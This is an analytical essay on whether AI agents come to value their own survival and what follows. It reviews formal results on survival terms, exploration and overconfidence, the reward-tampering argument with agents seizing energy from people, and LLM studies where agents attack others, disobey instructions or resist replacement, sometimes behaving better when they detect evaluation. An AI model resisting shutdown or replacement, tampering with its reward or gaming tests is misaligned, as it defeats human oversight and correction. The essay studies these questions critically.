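Some researchers want to give machines a vulnerability more like that of living things. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. They argue that feelings reflect how well the body is doing this, and that events matter to an organism because they affect homeostasis.

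Engineers usually protect robots by making them hard. Man and Damasio propose soft bodies full of sensors, which would register damage and help the robot regulate its own condition. The robot would run a real risk of breaking down. They hope this would give it goals of its own, help it act sensibly in unfamiliar situations and perhaps give it an equivalent of feeling. To make it safe for others, they suggest also giving it empathy, so that harm to others would feel bad to it.

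Giving a robot damage sensors is closer to evolution's solution than a survival term is, because damage signals arrive while the robot can still learn from them. But like a prey animal's fear, these signals only protect the robot if it can't turn them off. A robot that learned to silence its sensors would feel better while its body fell apart.

Vulnerability alone does not seem to produce feeling. Fisher's vacuum cleaner has to recharge, the simulated prey die if they run out of energy, and Yoshida's agent had to keep its battery charged, but nobody has shown that any of them feels anything. Man and Damasio would need to explain what a soft body adds. If their approach worked, it would raise an ethical problem, because a machine that can feel good can presumably also suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial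 consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

A robot that valued its own survival would also have a reason to resist shutdown, and its empathy might not always outweigh that reason. Fisher prefers a machine that avoids damage without fearing death. It would weigh harm to its mind against harm to people, and give much less weight to harm to its body. He adds that since everything ends eventually, extreme measures to survive make no ultimate difference. That argument would have little effect on an agent that discounts the future, because it would give almost no weight to such a distant end.

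Man and Damasio's proposal to make robots vulnerable would also conflict with ordinary engineering practice. The owner of an expensive robot will want to back it up, and a robot whose memory and control program are stored elsewhere risks only its body. To make the robot as vulnerable as a living thing, its designers would have to leave out the backup on purpose.

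## What valuing survival does in the long run

The examples so far mostly involved one or two decisions. Over thousands of steps, a survival term also affects what an agent learns, because an agent that avoids an action gets no further evidence about it.

### Why a survival agent stops exploring

Ring and Orseau describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent's program alone, while action 0 deletes it for one step and restores it at the next. Each use of action 0 therefore lowers the survival agent's total by 1. Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it will never choose action 0 again. The environment could later change so that action 0 protected the agent, and the agent would never find out.

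Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that action 0 now leads to a shelter, which would keep it running for 20 extra steps. If the action doesn't lead there, the agent loses one step. Trying is worthwhile when $20p > 1-p$, or when $p$ is above about 5%. Each failed attempt lowers $p$. Once $p$ falls below 5%, the agent stops trying and collects no evidence that could raise $p$ again. If a failed attempt instead ended the agent for good and lost it 100 steps, the agent would have to be about 83% sure of the shelter before trying.

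Agents without a survival term can stop exploring too. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Trying again would then give an expected average reward of at most 0.46, so the agent gives up on the action.

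The paper's main theorem concerns agents that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, their expected reward approaches the best still achievable from their current position. Such an agent has to keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it abandoned one after ten attempts. In some possible world that is identical to its own up to that point, an eleventh attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would stay well below the best achievable reward in that world, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

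If one of these sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. With unlimited attempts, the chance is zero. Theorem 1 therefore states that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or lose access to every means of its destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that cannot find any way to destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

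One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

A survival term would not save an asymptotically optimal agent. The theorem covers any rewards between 0 and 1, with or without a survival bonus, as long as no plan earns almost the maximum reward forever. An agent with a working delusion box might have such a plan if it could reduce its risk of shutdown toward zero. The theorem would then not apply to every asymptotically optimal agent, although Cohen and colleagues say all the designs known at the time would still try everything.

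An agent that wants to last therefore has to leave some questions unanswered. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal, may stop exploring. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor that could be a person. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more, and this probability falls toward zero over time. In the long run, Mentee collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Mentee is safe this way only if the mentor avoids fatal actions.

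### Why surviving a risk makes it seem smaller

An agent that keeps taking a risk, and survives, becomes steadily more confident that the risk does not exist. Martin and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypotheses. One is the true environment, in which the agent can die. The other is a safe version of the same environment, which removes the chance of death and scales up the other probabilities until they add up to 1. If the risky hypothesis gives a probability $L_k$ of death at step $k$, then after $t$ steps

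$$\text{odds of risky to safe} = \text{starting odds} \times (1-L_1)(1-L_2)\cdots(1-L_t)$$

No factor is greater than 1, so the odds can never rise (Theorem 10). The only event that would count in favor of the risky hypothesis is the agent's own death, and the agent cannot learn from that. Suppose an agent starts with equal belief in the two hypotheses, and the true risk is 10% per step:

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky hypothesis | Agent's estimate of its risk per step | Agents still running |
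|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

In the risky world, the odds an agent gives to its world being risky fall in proportion to the number of surviving agents. An agent there becomes 20 to 1 confident that it is safe only by surviving something that destroys 95% of agents like it. Few of the agents that start out therefore become seriously overconfident, but all of those that survive long enough do.

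Theorem 11 extends the result to AIXI, whose estimate of its risk of death approaches zero as it goes on surviving, whatever the true risk. Watching other agents die doesn't prevent this, because a hypothesis under which only this agent is safe predicts the same observations. AIXI may assign that hypothesis a lower probability at first, which delays the fall in its estimate.

The agent grows more confident only about risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it learns nothing about jumping and can go on believing that a jump would be fatal.

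A survival term affects which risks an agent takes, and so what it becomes overconfident about. Suppose a shortcut brings 0.3 more reward per step than a safe route, and the agent starts with the beliefs in the table. For simplicity, this example counts the shutdown penalty but not the loss of later rewards. With a penalty of 5, the agent expects to lose 0.25 per step, so it takes the shortcut. If it knew the risk was 10%, it would expect to lose 0.5 and would keep to the safe route. The agent becomes less likely to correct this mistake with each step it survives.

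With a penalty of 20, the expected loss is 1, so the agent never takes the shortcut and its beliefs don't change. If the shortcut is in fact safe, the agent gives up 0.3 at every step for the rest of its life.

### What counts as the same agent

The survival agent gets credit only for its original program, so any improvement counts as its end. Suppose it has a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of deletion per step, which makes its future worth 5.3. The agent would refuse an update that cut the risk to 1%, because the updated program scores nothing. If the score also counted the updated program, the agent's future after the update would be worth 9.2.

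The agent would accept a temporary change to its program. If a different program could run safely for one step, reduce the risk to 1% and then restore the original, it would lose one step and have a future worth 8.3.

A designer, or an agent that adds its own survival term, could choose a broader rule:

| What the term counts | Accepts an improvement | Gains from a running copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
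| The original program on its present machine | No | No | Nobody can update it |
| The original program on any machine | No | Yes | It may copy itself too much |
| Any successor that the current version approves | Yes | Yes, if it approves the copy | It can drift far from the original |
| Any system that pursues the same goal | Yes | Yes, if the copy keeps the goal | It resists a change of goal |

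Cohen and colleagues leave their definition of destruction open partly because an agent might arrange for a copy to continue its work on another machine after the original stops receiving rewards. On some theories of personal identity, the agent has then not been destroyed.

If a term counts the agent as surviving while at least one copy runs, extra copies soon add little to the term's value. If three copies each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. A term that gave a separate bonus for every copy would reward copying without limit.

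An agent that counts approved successors as its own survival can accept updates, but small changes add up. If each version keeps a randomly chosen 99% of the previous version's code, only about 37% of the original remains after 100 updates. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this drift, but it would eventually block further improvement.

An agent whose survival term counts any system with the same goal no longer values its own survival for its own sake. It would give way to a better system that pursued the goal, but would still resist anyone who tried to change the goal. A realistic agent that added a survival term to protect its work would have most reason to choose this version, because narrower versions can make it refuse help with that work.

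### Securing a reward forever

An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still try to make that reward more secure. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne discuss the consequences in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). A short account of their argument in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, begins with a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward.

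The reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so the agent doesn't know which one determines the reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera sees.

A piece of paper with a 1 on it would give the agent the maximum reward, but asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference might still damage the camera that reads it. The agent could always use more energy to reduce these risks, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. According to University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this would leave people no energy for activities such as growing food.

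The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The agent plans over a long period and aims at the reward it will receive.
- It considers it plausible that the reward depends on the camera, and it can test this without risking much reward.
- It can become powerful enough to control its surroundings, and it would beat humans in a direct competition.
- More energy always makes its reward a little safer.

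The last assumption allows the benefit of extra energy to become very small. Take an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that gets a reward of 1 per step until shutdown, and suppose it can keep halving its risk:

| Number of halvings | Risk of shutdown per step | Value of the agent's future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.3 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 66.9 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 89.0 |
| 6 | 0.016% | 98.5 |
| 7 | 0.008% | 99.2 |

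The value never exceeds 100, but each halving brings it closer. An agent that loses nothing by working on its defenses, such as one with a delusion box, has no reason to stop. If each halving instead reduced its total reward by 1, it would stop after the sixth, because the seventh would add only about 0.8. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent whose only remaining aim is to keep its reward, or whose only aim is to survive. An agent that also had work to do would eventually gain more from the work than from further safety.

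The first assumption is the most disputed. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether trained systems aim at reward, which Turner also doubts. If they don't, a trained agent might not try to tamper with the camera.

Designers might also build an agent that judges the future by its current reward function, as Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. Such an agent has no incentive to rewrite the function, but it might still tamper with the function's input, for example by putting paper in front of the camera.

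Competition with humans is also less certain than the argument implies. A fight over energy could damage the camera, so an agent might be safer if it traded with people or went somewhere they did not want to be. That objection fails if the agent is too powerful for people to endanger it, but they still use energy it could add to its defenses. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne suggest that governments could ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include humans.

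### Selection among many agents

A population can become more cautious even if no agent in it changes its values. Suppose half of a large group of agents have a 10% risk of shutdown per step because they ignore danger, and the other half have a 1% risk because they avoid it. After 20 steps, the careful agents make up 87% of those still running. After 50 steps, they make up 99%. Fear of predators evolved in simulated prey in a similar way, except that the survivors also passed it on to their young.

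This has little bearing on whether a single agent would add a survival term to itself. The careless agents in the example disappeared without judging that they should have been more careful. A realistic agent that knew these figures might still prefer a short life in which it achieved more.

Agents that survive don't necessarily value survival either. Some last because they are lucky, because their tasks are safe or because their owners protect them. Anyone who studies only long-running agents will find many that avoided danger, because of the same selection effect that means AIXI sees only histories in which it lived.

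When people decide which AI systems to run and copy, selection can favor usefulness over caution. Suppose the careless agents in the example do better work, so at each step their operators increase the number still running by 15%, while nobody copies the careful ones. The careless population grows by 3.5% per step and the careful one shrinks by 1%. After 50 steps, 90% of the agents are careless. Operators may also prefer systems that accept replacement, which would select against a survival term.

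### Language models in a foraging simulation

Language models sometimes act to protect themselves in simulations, although nobody has given them a survival term. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested agents run by eight language models on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 from each food source and died when its energy ran out. The instructions explained these rules and said that agents could share energy or kill others to take it, but did not give the agents a goal.

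In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Agents run by GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and those run by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

The researchers then added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the added sentence may instead have changed the kind of story the model was continuing, which would explain the result just as well.

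The samples also appear to be very small. All the reported percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have dropped from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

In a further test, agents were told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the path was safe, and in the other it crossed a poison zone that the instructions described as deadly.

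| Model | Followed the instruction, safe path | Followed the instruction, poison zone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that survival instincts can override instructions and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results give little support to the claim about size, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and always followed the instruction to cross the poison. Refusing to cross could also serve the task, since an agent that dies on the way cannot collect the treasure. The two-agent test is better evidence on this point because its agents had no assigned task that survival could help them complete.

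Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned these tendencies from human text, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. The models may have acquired something like a survival term, or they may be imitating what a person or fictional character would do when running out of energy. The prompt encouraged imitation by asking each agent for its "thoughts and feelings". The agents behaved similarly when the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording, so that phrase alone does not explain the attacks. But the prompt still told agents that they could die and listed attacking as an option.

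When food was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini also reproduced without being told to. This is weak evidence of a drive to reproduce, because reproduction, too, was on the list of actions.

### Language models that judge their own replacement

A survival term should make an agent's judgment depend on whether its own future is at stake. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested this by giving 23 models the same decision in two roles, as a deployed system that might be replaced and as the proposed replacement. The replacement's average test score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points.

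The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that system's role, but recommended switching when it was in the replacement's role. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. In the old system's role, models often cited switching costs that the scenario did not mention, but they dismissed the same costs in the replacement's role.

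The models also made the same decisions as outside judges. In the models with the highest rates, the answers given as the replacement usually agreed with these neutral answers, while those given as the deployed system did not. This suggests that the inconsistency came mainly from resistance to replacement. When the difference in performance was small, however, gpt-oss-20b mostly sided with the deployed system as a neutral judge, so the bias in those cases seems to come from the replacement promoting itself.

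The rate also depended on how the prompt described the new system's relation to the old one. When the prompt called the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% in a standard version of the model Qwen3-30B and from 33.2% to 16.7% in its reasoning version. Calling the new system a competitor raised both rates by about 5 points. An agent that counts an approved successor as itself would behave like this, but the reasoning version's drop is uncertain because its baseline rate varied so much between runs.

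In another test with real benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. Models may have learned to favor their own product family from text about those products or from deliberate training.

Role-playing could explain much of the self-preservation rate. People assigned to one side of a debate often use arguments they would reject if they were on the other side, without fearing for their survival. The neutral judge has no side to represent, so comparing it with the two roles cannot separate concern for oneself from loyalty to an assigned role. A model that had to argue for someone else's system would be a better comparison. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the rate measures choices, not motives.

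A low rate is also ambiguous. In trials with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced 51% to 100% of the time, depending on the challenger, even though some challengers had worse scores. Its consistency may come from deference rather than good judgment. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated reduced its rate to 19.7%, so some models may also behave better when they recognize a test.

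Other researchers try to separate motives when they score a model's answers. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10 on which ordinary reasoning about finishing a task scores 3 or 4, and clear self-preservation begins at 5. A scorer still has to infer the motive from what the model writes or does.

Some language models have also resisted shutdown in tests, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behavior triggered by the scenarios. The two studies it reviews placed models in an immediate crisis. Neither tested whether a model would gather resources or take other precautions long before a threat appeared.
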